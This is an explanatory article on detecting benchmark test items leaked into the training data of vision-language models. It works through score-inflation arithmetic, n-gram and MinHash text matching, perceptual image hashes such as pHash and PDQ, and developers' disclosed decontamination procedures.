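# Keeping Test Items Out of Training Data: Duplicate Detection for Benchmarks That Combine Images and Text

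## What has to be kept apart, and how a leaked item changes a score

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers measure such models with benchmarks, which are collections of test items. A test item usually consists of an image, a question and a correct answer, such as a bar chart, the question "Which year had the highest sales?" and the answer "2019". The score is the share of items the model answers correctly. Readers take it as an estimate of how well the model would do on charts and questions it hasn't seen. The estimate fails if the model trained on the test items, because a model can memorise "2019" without being able to read a chart.

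A leak, or contamination, occurs when the training data contain a test item or something close enough to help a model answer it. Decontamination means finding leaked items and removing them from either the training data or the test set.

### Training, validation and test splits

The standard safeguard is to divide a dataset into three parts, called splits. The model learns from the training split. Developers use the validation split to make choices such as when to stop training or which version to keep. They then score the final model on the test split. This split must also be separate from the validation split, because a developer who tries fifty versions will tend to pick one that happens to suit the validation items.

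Practice is looser than this. For example, COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with captions and labelled objects, has a test split that must be scored through a server. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) note in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* that some papers report validation results instead, while others add the validation images to their training data to improve performance. The training split of COCO's 2017 edition also includes validation images from the 2014 edition, so anyone who trains on the newer edition and reports a score on the older validation split has trained on test images.

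### Where in training a test item can turn up

Training a vision-language model takes several stages, each with its own data. Most developers start with a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers, and a language model already trained on a very large body of text. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) divides the rest of training into four phases: pretraining on images with text, fine-tuning on worked examples of tasks, optimisation towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

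A benchmark's questions and answers can appear in a model's text pretraining data, even though that data contains no images. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this with MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are all meant to require their pictures. They gave six language models the questions without the pictures and invited them to reply "I don't know". One model still answered 25.6% correctly, and the other five between 3.4% and 13.2%. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence of leaked text. Blind guessing among four options would also score about 25%, so their interpretation depends on their separate check that the invitation suppressed guessing.

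*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives the scale of the later training stages for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models. Image-text pretraining began with about 67 billion tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of images) and continued for roughly 2.1 trillion more. Fine-tuning used about 1.2 million examples, and reinforcement learning for reasoning used about 30,000 problems. A single test item is therefore a far larger share of the reinforcement learning data than of the pretraining data, and reinforcement learning rewards the model directly for reaching the right answer.

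Test items have leaked at that last stage. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind Olmo 3, a text-only language model with public training data. The model's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

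The stages are not always separate. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) contrasts late fusion, which starts with text and adds images later, with early fusion, which mixes them from the first step. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards early fusion. Under early fusion, a complete test item, with picture, question and answer, can enter training at the start.

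A developer who builds on someone else's language model can search the image-text data but usually not the text that model was already trained on, which may contain test items. The DatologyAI team acknowledges that its filtering leaves this risk in place. Training the language model in-house helps only partly. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, trained their own on 75 billion tokens of text, but they used a ready-made vision encoder and so still depended on whatever images it had been trained on.

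### Kinds of leak, and how they arise by accident

Ramos and colleagues distinguish overlap within a dataset from overlap between datasets. Within ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they found identical copies of 1.58% of the validation images in the training split. Overlap between datasets can be larger. About a tenth of the OpenImages test images had an identical or nearly identical counterpart in LAION, a set of some 400 million images from the web. The builders of a dataset can fix overlap within it before release, but they can't control its overlap with other datasets, because that depends on what other people later choose to train on.

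The other distinction is between exposure to the image alone and exposure to the image together with its answer. A model trained on a photograph with an unrelated caption has less information about the test item than one also trained on the question and answer. The distinction isn't sharp, because another annotation can reveal the answer. *12-in-1* (Lu, Goswami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a training phrase, "blue striped ball", attached to a photograph that later appears in a test with the question "What color is the striped ball?" An exposed answer can also be wrong. Ramos and colleagues found that the leak lowered accuracy where ImageNet's training label for an image contradicted the validation label.

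Test items can leak into training data without anyone cheating. Benchmarks are posted on public web pages, and a crawler that collects billions of pages will pick some of them up. Many datasets also share a source of photos. COCO, Flickr30k, OpenImages and the test and validation images of ImageNet all come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so two teams working independently can choose the same photo.

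The third cause, and probably the largest for labelled data, is re-annotation. Photographs with good labels are expensive, so researchers write new questions for old ones. Lu and colleagues compared twelve datasets built for different tasks. Every test image of RefCOCO, in which a model must locate the object that a phrase describes, was also in the training or validation data for COCO captions. Of the test images of SNLI-VE, which asks whether a sentence fits a picture, 94% were in the corresponding data of Flickr30k. Removing every task's test images from every other task's training data shrank that data by about 11% on average. Developers still pool such datasets. The Qwen team, for example, lists COCO, OpenImages and RefCOCO among the sources for teaching its models to locate objects. Pooling is harmless if the developer first finds and removes the test images of all the benchmarks concerned.

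### The vocabulary of searching

A hash is a short string that a fixed rule computes from a file. Identical files always give identical hashes, so a computer can compare the strings instead of the files. A toy rule could add up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet. "Cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24 and "cot" gives 38, which shows that the words differ. But "act" also gives 24, a false match. Such matches are extremely rare with real file hashes. Changing one pixel of an image usually changes its whole file hash. A perceptual hash instead gives similar-looking images similar strings, such as 10110010 and 10110011, which differ in one of eight digits.

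An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces to represent an image or a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a photograph has the embedding (3, 4), a cropped copy has (4, 3) and an unrelated picture has (4, −3). Each embedding has length 5. The photograph scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 with its copy and (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 with the unrelated picture. Two embeddings with the same direction score 1.

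A threshold is the similarity above which a search treats a pair as a match. The cropped copy counts as a match at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.98. Ramos and colleagues used these two values, 0.98 for identical images and 0.95 for nearly identical ones.

Precision and recall measure how well a search finds leaked items. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and a search flags 60 items, 45 of which are real leaks. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real leaks, is 45/60, or 75%. Recall, the share of real leaks that the search flagged, is 45/50, or 90%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

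### How much a leak moves the score

Let p be the share of test items that have leaked, C the model's accuracy on the clean items and L its accuracy on the leaked ones. The reported accuracy R is the weighted average of the two:

R = (1 − p) C + p L

Subtracting C from both sides gives the inflation:

R − C = p (L − C)

Inflation is the leaked share times the gap in accuracy between leaked and clean items. If 5% of items are leaked (p), and accuracy is 70% on clean items (C) and 95% on leaked ones (L), reported accuracy is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 95 = 71.25%. The inflation is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 points, which is easy to overlook in the total even though the gap is 25 points.

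The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for any division of a test set and cannot show whether the leak caused the gap. Pictures that circulate widely on the web may be easier to begin with. If the model would have scored 85% on those same 50 items without training on them, the leak added only 0.05 × (95 − 85) = 0.5 points, and the other 0.75 came from the items being easier. Real comparisons between leaked and clean items have this problem.

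Errors in the search also distort the estimate. In the example above, the 60 flagged items include 15 clean ones, and the 940 items that look clean include 5 leaks. Accuracy on the apparently clean items is then about 70.13%, and the estimated inflation is 1.12 points instead of 1.25. A worse search would shrink the estimate further, so a low estimate can mean either that leaks have little effect on the score or that the search missed most of them.

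A change of a point or so in the score may not matter for a rough idea of what a model can do, but it matters for ranking models. The table assumes 95% accuracy on leaked items throughout.

| Model | Accuracy on clean items | Share leaked | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 71.25% |
| B | 71% | 0% | 71.00% |
| C | 71% | 1% | 71.24% |
| D | 90% | 5% | 90.25% |

Model B is a full point better than A but ranks below it. Model C is as good as B, has a small leak of its own, and almost ties with A. Leaks do not cancel out even when two models have equal overlap, as A and D do. The stronger model has less to gain from a leak, so its lead narrows from 20 points to 19.

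Margins this thin are common. On LogicVista, a visual reasoning benchmark, the Qwen team reported 72.2 for its largest model, 72.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the table's assumption, a leak of under 2% of the items to one model would be enough to reorder all three. Chance can also move scores by this much, since a score of 70% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A larger benchmark reduces that error, but it doesn't reduce the inflation from leaked items if the leaked share stays the same.

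### How alike is the same?

The discussion so far has taken p as given, but p depends on what counts as a leaked item. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared images from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with a large public collection of medical figures. One embedding network flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images as having a very close neighbour in the collection, and another flagged 4.2%. Both thresholds corresponded to a cosine similarity above 0.98. When they inspected the 20 most strictly flagged images by eye, they found the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. The matches were almost all false alarms if the aim was to find copies, but perhaps not if the aim was to find material that might help with the test.

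How alike, then, must two items be to count as the same? The field has no agreed answer, and the main positions are these:

- Only an exact copy counts, with the same file, the same pixels or the same words.
- Any version of the same picture counts, whatever edits it has gone through and whatever question comes with it.
- The picture and the text must both match, as the DatologyAI team holds, because a familiar photograph with a new question is legitimate training material.
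- The same problem counts even in different words, which for Spiesberger and colleagues means that learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test item.
- A shared origin counts, so that two different scans of one patient, or two frames of one video, must not fall on opposite sides of the divide.
- No comparison with old data will do for long, and benchmarks need a continuing supply of new items, which is the reasoning behind *MMBench-Live* (2026).

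## Exact copies, found with file hashes and shared word sequences

On the strictest of these views, only an exact copy counts as a leak, and anyone who reports a leak should be able to show the copy. A copy still counts if it has trivial differences, such as in capitalization, but a chart that resembles the test chart or a reworded test question does not.

The main argument for this view is that anyone can check a match. If a developer reports that a sentence from a test question occurs in a training document, a sceptic can compare the two texts. Embedding matches are harder to verify. For example, Xu and colleagues had to inspect the SLAKE scans by eye.

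Exact matching also takes little computation. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built a searchable record of the Pile, a public 1,254 GiB collection of training text, in about 12 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to compute embeddings for 260 GB of text, roughly a fifth as much. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says word matching dominates in practice because it is simple and scalable, and describes the computation needed for embedding searches as prohibitive for large datasets.

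The last argument for an exact search is that it removes little legitimate data. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on language models built from counts of word sequences, discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive words) also occurred in the evaluation texts. This removed 730,437 of the 931 million documents in RedPajama, a public training set, so even if every removal was a mistake, only 0.08% of the documents were lost.

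However, the rule was also lenient. A 1,000-word web page that quotes a 60-word test question shares only about 5% of its 13-grams with that question, so it stays in the training data. None of RedPajama's 476 million documents from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, met the 80% limit. When a search removes little training data, there may have been few copies of test items to find, or the search may have missed them.

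### Hashing the file or the pixels

The file hashes described earlier usually come from MD5 or SHA-256, two cryptographic hash functions. Both split a file into 64-byte blocks and mix each block into a running state with additions, bit shifts and logical operations. The state after the last block is the hash. MD5 produces 128 bits, normally written as 32 hexadecimal digits, and SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Every block affects all the mixing that follows, so changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.

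Two different files are very unlikely to share a hash by accident. Among N different files, the chance that any two share a hash of k bits is about N² / 2^(k+1). For ten billion images and MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes, this is 10^20 / 2^129, or about 1.5 × 10^−19. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This makes MD5 unsuitable for detecting forgeries, but it matters little to someone looking for accidental copies, who can use SHA-256 anyway.

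A developer hashes every test image once and stores the hashes in a lookup table, then hashes each training image and checks whether its hash is in the table. With 10,000 test images and a billion training images, this takes a billion lookups instead of ten trillion comparisons.

The developer has to choose what to hash. An image file contains more than a picture: it also holds metadata, such as the camera model and the date, and it stores the picture in compressed form. Software that opens the file decodes it into a grid of colour values, one set per pixel. Hashing the file's bytes and hashing the decoded pixels give different results after some kinds of change:

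| Change to the image | File hash still matches? | Pixel hash still matches? |
|---|---|---|
| New file name or folder | Yes | Yes |
| Edited date or camera model in the metadata | No | Yes |
| PNG saved again with stronger lossless compression | No | Yes |
| JPEG saved again at a different quality | No | No |
| Resizing or cropping | No | No |

Renaming an image file doesn't change its bytes, so a hash of the file and a hash of the pixels both still match. Editing the metadata changes the file hash but not the pixel hash. Resaving a JPEG at a different quality rounds off fine detail differently, which shifts many pixels by a shade or two, and resizing calculates each new pixel from several old ones. In both cases the picture looks the same to a person, but the new hashes are unrelated to the old ones.

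The same image file can produce different pixel hashes when different software decodes it. Some programs apply the metadata tag for rotating the picture and others ignore it, and two JPEG decoders can round pixel values slightly differently. Developers therefore have to decode all images with the same software into the same format before hashing them.

In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) used this method on public collections of vine leaf photographs after noticing that models reached near-perfect accuracy on several of them. Pixel hashes showed that two collections, PlantVillage and New Plant Diseases, shared 4,062 images, the whole grape section of PlantVillage. A third, the Grape Leaf Disease Dataset, shared 1,598 images with each of the other two. A model trained on PlantVillage had scored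 100% on New Plant Diseases, and without the hashes this would have looked like success on independent data.

The same search found no shared images for the Grape Leaf Disease Augmented Dataset, whose pictures are artificially altered. The dataset may still contain altered copies of the other collections' photographs, because exact hashes would miss them. This limitation is serious for web images, which sites routinely resize and recompress on upload.

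### Normalising text and looking for shared passages

Two copies of a question can differ in capitals, spacing or punctuation, so a text search usually begins with normalisation, which removes differences that the developer considers trivial. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training set built mainly from permissively licensed text, lists four steps. The first replaces variants of the same character, such as full-width digits, with a standard form. The next two convert everything to lower case and split the text into words, and the last deletes common words such as "the" and "which". The question "Which year had the highest sales?" might become "year highest sales".

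For GPT-4, OpenAI took normalisation further by removing all spaces and symbols, leaving only letters and digits. It then picked three random 50-character substrings from each test item, or used the whole item if it was shorter than 50 characters. If any of these strings occurred in a training example, the item counted as contaminated. Random sampling reduces the computation but can miss partial copies. Suppose a training document contains the first 200 characters of a 400-character item. A random substring falls entirely within the copied half 43% of the time, so at least one of three does about 81% of the time.

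OpenAI used these matches to discard test items and recalculate the scores, not to clean the training data. It didn't explicitly check the human-feedback training data for test items, reasoning that this set was small and unlikely to contain any particular question.

N-gram matching compares all the sequences of n words in a document with those in a test item. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. A developer can flag any document that shares a single n-gram with a test item, or only those that share more than some proportion. Procedures differ in the units they count. According to *Automated Program Repair* (2024), GPT-3's procedure used lower-case words separated by spaces, with the punctuation removed. Others count tokens, which are often only pieces of words, so 20 tokens are around 15 English words.

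The choice of n is a compromise. Short sequences recur by chance. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere in the sample. The figure fell to 7.5% for 25 characters and about 1.6% for 50, which is close to the average length of eight words. A shared string of 50 characters is therefore fairly good evidence of copying.

However, a small edit can remove every long sequence that two texts share. A 25-word question contains thirteen 13-grams, all of which include the 13th word, so replacing that word with a synonym changes every one of them. The same edit changes only five of the question's twenty-one 5-grams.

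Checking every position in trillions of words is slow, so developers take shortcuts. Marone and Van Durme cut the training text into consecutive tiles of 50 characters, hashed each tile, and stored the hashes in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits in which each stored item switches on a few positions. To check a test item, they moved a 50-character window along it one character at a time and looked up each window in the filter. A copied passage can straddle the border between two tiles, but any passage of at least 99 characters (2n − 1 for tiles of n characters) must contain one whole tile.

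A Bloom filter never misses a stored tile, but it wrongly reports a match about once in a thousand lookups. Several matches in a row, each 50 characters after the last, are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The filter for the Pile takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. Lookups in this filter showed that the Pile contained a complete document from a 2020 test of translation between English and Inuktitut.

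*Olmo 3* (2025) introduces decon, a tool that works in two phases. It first checks n-grams at regular intervals in each training document. When one matches a benchmark, the tool counts how many n-grams on either side also match. The researchers remove the document if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set after reading many examples.

Some of the leaks were whole test or validation splits, with the benchmark's questions and answers copied exactly into templates. Many of these splits were in Flan and Nemotron, two datasets that other developers also train on. Exact matching is enough to find leaks like these.

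### Estimating similarity with MinHash

N-gram searches find passages that two texts share. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in the 1990s, instead estimates how similar two texts are as a whole. It first turns each text into a set of words. "Which year had the highest sales?" becomes {which, year, had, the, highest, sales}, and "Which year had the lowest sales?" becomes {which, year, had, the, lowest, sales}.

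The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two questions share five words and have seven between them, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Computing this directly for every pair of documents would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers, each from a different hash function. A hash function assigns a number to every word, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number in each set. Suppose one function gives "year" 12, "lowest" 25, "the" 33, "had" 48, "sales" 54, "which" 61 and "highest" 70. The smallest number is 12 for both questions, so their minimum hashes agree. If another function gives "lowest" 8, "year" 19 and every other word a higher number, the minimum is 19 for the first question and 8 for the second.

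The probability that the two minima are equal is exactly the Jaccard similarity. A good hash function assigns numbers to words as if at random, so each of the seven words is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If one of the five shared words receives it, that number is the minimum of both sets. If "highest" or "lowest" receives it, the minima differ because only one of the questions contains that word. The probability that the minima are equal is therefore 5/7. With 128 different hash functions, the share that give equal minima estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 0.04.

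Comparing 128 numbers for every pair of documents would still be too slow with billions of documents. Banding solves this by dividing the 128 numbers into groups, for example 16 bands of 8. Two documents become candidates for a closer look only if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. A computer can find these candidates by sorting documents into buckets by the contents of each band, without comparing pairs.

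Let s be the similarity, r the number of hashes in a band and b the number of bands. All the hashes in one band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of catching the pair is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For 16 bands of 8 and a similarity of 0.8, s^r is about 0.168, and P = 1 − 0.832^16, or about 95%. At a similarity of 0.5, P is only about 6%. Dividing the same 128 hashes into more and shorter bands catches more pairs, including many that are not very similar:

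| Jaccard similarity | 16 bands of 8 | 32 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two questions about sales have different answers, yet 16 bands of 8 would pair them about two times in three. Sets of short word sequences work better than sets of single words. With three-word sequences, the questions share two out of six, so their similarity falls to 0.33 and the chance of pairing them drops to about 1 in 400.

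MinHash works well for removing repeated documents from a training set, and Marone and Van Durme note that the developers of GPT-3 and other models used it that way. It works less well for decontamination, because a test item is often a small part of a long document. If a 1,000-word page contains a 50-word question in full, the similarity is at most about 0.05, and 16 bands of 8 would almost never detect the match. This may be why none of the model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed reports using MinHash for decontamination.

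### What laboratories disclose

That survey covers releases from seven developers. The table gives the procedures it lists.

| Model | Text procedure listed by Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | 50-character substrings |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| Qwen and Qwen2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams of unstated length, and a semantic step without details |
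| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, with further checks only after a first match |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, substrings and 20-grams |

Apart from Gemini's unexplained semantic step, every method in the table compares characters or words. The n-gram lengths are less definite than they look. Marone and Van Durme describe GPT-3's procedure as using between 8 and 13 words, depending on the test set, so 13 is the top of a range. For Olmo 3, the survey cites a section of the team's paper whose main text describes the search but gives no n-gram length. An n-gram length also means little without the rule for how much overlap is too much, which the survey's table omits.

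Anthropic describes such rules in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.5. It removed training documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For benchmarks with longer items, it removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with the benchmark. The first rule keeps pages that quote an example or two, but it can also leave up to four complete test items in a document.

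The card describes a third method, which relies on benchmark writers to add a canary string, an arbitrary series of characters that occurs nowhere else. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string. This filter makes almost no false matches, but it misses copies of the questions that leave out the string.

Later Claude releases have mostly relied on this description. Anthropic refers back to it in the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and for Mythos it also added a perceptual-hash filter for images. The Mythos card also reports a check on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic chose items with distinctive answers and searched its whole pretraining data for the exact text. It found most of the question-and-answer pairs, despite the image filter and the rules for removing text. Exact search is therefore a useful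 audit even after decontamination, and what it finds depends heavily on the limits set in the removal rules.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on decontamination. It mentions deduplication in general terms and says that the training data may overlap with one benchmark, a set of mathematics problems taken from papers posted in June 2026.

Other developers have begun to use word matching, or something like it, only as a first step. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia reduced each training sample to its problem statement. It then used two simple similarity measures to select possible matches with 30 benchmarks, and a language model to judge each one. Nvidia removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of its post-training data, but these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the total.

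### What word matching misses, and what it flags by mistake

Paraphrasing is the easiest way to evade word matching, as the 25-word example shows. Word matching also misses translations completely, since a question in German shares almost no word sequences with its English original. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published procedures to training examples that posed the same problems as test items, and no procedure removed more than 6.5% of those examples.

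Copies that are nearly word for word can also escape detection. Of the matching pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces, a benchmark of programming problems, 15.3% contained an almost verbatim copy of the test item that differed just enough to avoid standard searches. Anthropic found that formatting differences had let through copies of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with rephrased versions and solutions. The leak showed in one of Claude Opus 4.5's answers, where the working ended with the fraction 27,903/32,768 and the instruction to add the two numbers. That gives 60,671, but the model then wrote the correct answer, 237.

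If a website lists a multiple-choice item's options in a different order, word sequences that run from one option into the next no longer match. The question itself still matches if it is long enough to contain an n-gram, but many questions about images are too short. For example, "Which year had the highest sales?" has six words, so it contains no 8-gram or 13-gram.

The Olmo team had a similar problem with DROP, a benchmark of short questions about long passages. The first version of the team's tool processed the benchmark incorrectly. The team now compares questions, answers and passages separately, relying mainly on the question and using the answer and passage as supporting evidence when the question is short.

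These methods don't detect text inside images. A training document may contain a test question and its answer in a scanned exam page or a screenshot of a quiz. An n-gram search will miss them unless the developer first runs text recognition on the image. A file hash won't match either, because the scan or screenshot is a different file from the benchmark's own picture.

False matches come mostly from text that many documents share. Exam instructions such as "choose the answer that best completes the sentence" can fill a whole n-gram without revealing anything about a particular item. MixtureVitae deletes such phrases before building its index. It also removes every 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training split, which leaves only sequences specific to the test. The Olmo team found that matching the labels A, B, C and D produced false matches, and switched to matching the full text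 of the answers.

The Olmo team deliberately removed material from every split of every benchmark because it used some training splits for evaluation. For DROP alone, this discarded over 60,000 training examples that other developers would consider fair to train on.

When a test item includes an image, its text may also appear in thousands of unrelated items. The question "What is the highest value in the chart?" fits any bar chart, so two datasets can both contain it without sharing any images or answers. In such cases, an exact text match is not evidence of a leak, so some developers also require the image to match.

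## Look-alike images, found with perceptual hashes and copy-detection models

Other developers compare only the images. They remove any training image that matches a test image, whatever question or caption comes with it. The match needn't be exact, since a model can learn what a chart shows just as well from a resized or recompressed copy as from the original.

The best reason to search for look-alike images is that people can reword a question in many ways while the picture stays recognisable. Word matching misses paraphrases and translations, but an image search for a test chart can find training documents that use it, including those whose captions reveal the answer.

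The rule also leaves enough training data for anyone who starts with plenty. *DataComp* (2023) describes a public pool of web images and captions for training models like CLIP, which learn to match the two. A search of 16.8 billion downloaded pairs flagged about 2.8%, or some 470 million, as near-duplicates of evaluation images. After removing these and filtering out unsafe images, the team still had 13.1 billion pairs, more than the 12.8 billion it needed. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (Metzger, 2023) applied the same search to figures from papers and removed 0.7% of those from arXiv preprints and 0.4% of those from biomedical articles.

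*ViCLIP-OT* (2026) presents a Vietnamese model for matching images with captions. Of the 558 test images in KTVIC, one of its benchmarks, 401 (71.9%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The researchers had too little Vietnamese training data to give any up, so they removed the images from the benchmark instead. With only 157 test images left, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 1.9 for all 558. The researchers therefore also tested the model on 1,305 images from KTVIC's training split that had passed the same check for near-duplicates.

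### How pHash works

pHash, a widely used perceptual hash, records only the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture. *Image::PHash*, the documentation of a program that computes it, and *Perceptual Hash*, a guide to the algorithm, describe these steps:

1. Shrink the image to 32 × 32 pixels and convert it to shades of grey. Every image becomes a grid of 1,024 brightness values, whatever its original size, shape and colours.
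2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which turns the 1,024 brightness values into 1,024 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how closely the picture follows one particular pattern of light and dark waves.
3. Keep the 8 × 8 coefficients in the upper left corner of the result. These belong to the broadest waves.
4. Find the median of these 64 coefficients.
5. Write 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for each of the others. This gives a hash of 64 bits.

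Let f(x, y) be the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both numbered from 0 to 31. Apart from constant factors, the transform is

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 64] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 64]

where the sum runs over all the pixels. The number u counts the half-waves across the picture and v counts those down it, so F(0, 0) is simply the total brightness. pHash keeps only u and v from 0 to 7. Even its finest light or dark band is therefore about a seventh of the picture wide, and much smaller details, such as the labels on a chart's axis, hardly affect the hash.

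A single row of four pixels is enough to show how the hash responds to edits. It has four coefficients, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 half-waves:

| Row of pixels | Coefficients | Median | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, −31.5, 0, −2.2 | −1.1 | 1010 |
| Brightened: 15, 25, 35, 45 | 120, −31.5, 0, −2.2 | −1.1 | 1010 |
| Every value doubled: 20, 40, 60, 80 | 200, −63.1, 0, −4.5 | −2.2 | 1010 |
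| Mirrored: 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100, 31.5, 0, 2.2 | 16.9 | 1100 |

Brightening the row changes only the first coefficient, and doubling the values doubles both the coefficients and their median, so neither edit changes the hash. Mirroring the row flips the signs of the second and fourth coefficients, which changes two of the four bits.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions in which they differ. The pHash hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of 64 bits on average, while those of a picture and a lightly edited copy differ in few or none. The developer chooses the largest distance that still counts as a match.

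### Difference hashing and PDQ

Difference hashing, or dHash, does not use the transform. DataEval, a toolkit for checking datasets, implements it by shrinking the image to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then comparing each pixel with its neighbour in the same row. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Hoyt's *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* describes using this hash to keep duplicates out of a collection of several hundred thousand travel photographs. DataEval recommends it for cropped or slightly shifted images, but the crop must be small, because a large one moves every comparison to a different part of the scene.

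PDQ is a longer hash that takes its main idea from pHash. Facebook made it public in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), to help websites recognise harmful pictures that people upload repeatedly. The imghash library computes it from a smoothed grid of 64 × 64 pixels and keeps 16 × 16 coefficients, which gives 256 bits. PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for pictures too uniform to identify reliably. Its developers suggest treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 30 bits.

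In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. After conversion to another file format, 99.96% of copies had hashes within 30 bits of the original's. Adding an opaque logo to one corner moved just over half of the hashes more than 30 bits away. Cropping had a larger effect. Removing less than 5% of the picture was enough to exceed 30 bits, and removing about 20% made the hash almost as different as that of an unrelated picture. Rotation by more than about 5 degrees had a similar effect.

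### Two training sets searched with pHash

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) describe *mOSCAR*, a collection of 303 million web documents in 163 languages, with 1.15 billion images. They removed every image whose pHash was identical to that of an image in their benchmarks or the benchmarks' training splits. This removed an average of 126,016 images for the languages with the most data, with up to 300,000 for English, and an average of 45 for the languages with the least.

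The method is as simple as a search with file hashes, and it finds many copies that file hashes miss, because resaving a picture often leaves its pHash unchanged. But it misses copies whose pHash differs by even one bit. The counts are also a poor measure of how many test items had leaked, because they include matches with training splits and the team had allowed each image to appear up to ten times per language.

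Futeral and colleagues removed the matching image and kept the rest of the document, so if a web page reproduces a test question next to its chart, the question and any answer stay in the training data.

*Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a more elaborate search. The team computed the pHash of each pretraining image and listed the positions of the 1s, so that a hash beginning 10110010 becomes a set beginning {1, 3, 4, 7}. They used MinHash to find pairs of sets that were probably similar, then computed their Jaccard similarity and treated pairs above 0.95 as matches. According to the report, this step identifies complex variations such as partial crops and local edits.

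Arithmetic suggests that it identifies very few of them. pHash compares 64 coefficients with their median, so about 32 of the hash's bits are 1s. The table shows how changes to such a hash affect the similarity.

| Change to a hash with 32 ones | Jaccard similarity | Above 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32/32 = 1 | Yes |
| A single 1 becomes 0 | 31/32 = 0.97 | Yes |
| A single 0 becomes 1 | 32/33 = 0.97 | Yes |
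| One 1 becomes 0 and one 0 becomes 1 | 31/33 = 0.94 | No |
| Four 1s become 0 and four 0s become 1 | 28/36 = 0.78 | No |

The rule therefore allows at most one changed bit. If the hash has exactly 32 ones, two hashes can hardly ever differ by a single bit, because whenever one coefficient falls below the median, another must rise above it. Dalins and colleagues observed the same pattern with PDQ, where almost all distances between good-quality images were even. Unless the Keye team used a variant of pHash with a different cut-off, such as the mean, its rule matches only identical hashes, like the rule for mOSCAR.

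PDQ's limit of 30 bits in 256 corresponds to seven or eight bits in 64. To tolerate eight changed bits, the Keye team would have needed to lower its Jaccard threshold from 0.95 to just under 0.78. At 0.95, the search can find a copy with a tiny logo in the corner if the logo doesn't change the hash, but a crop would usually change too many bits.

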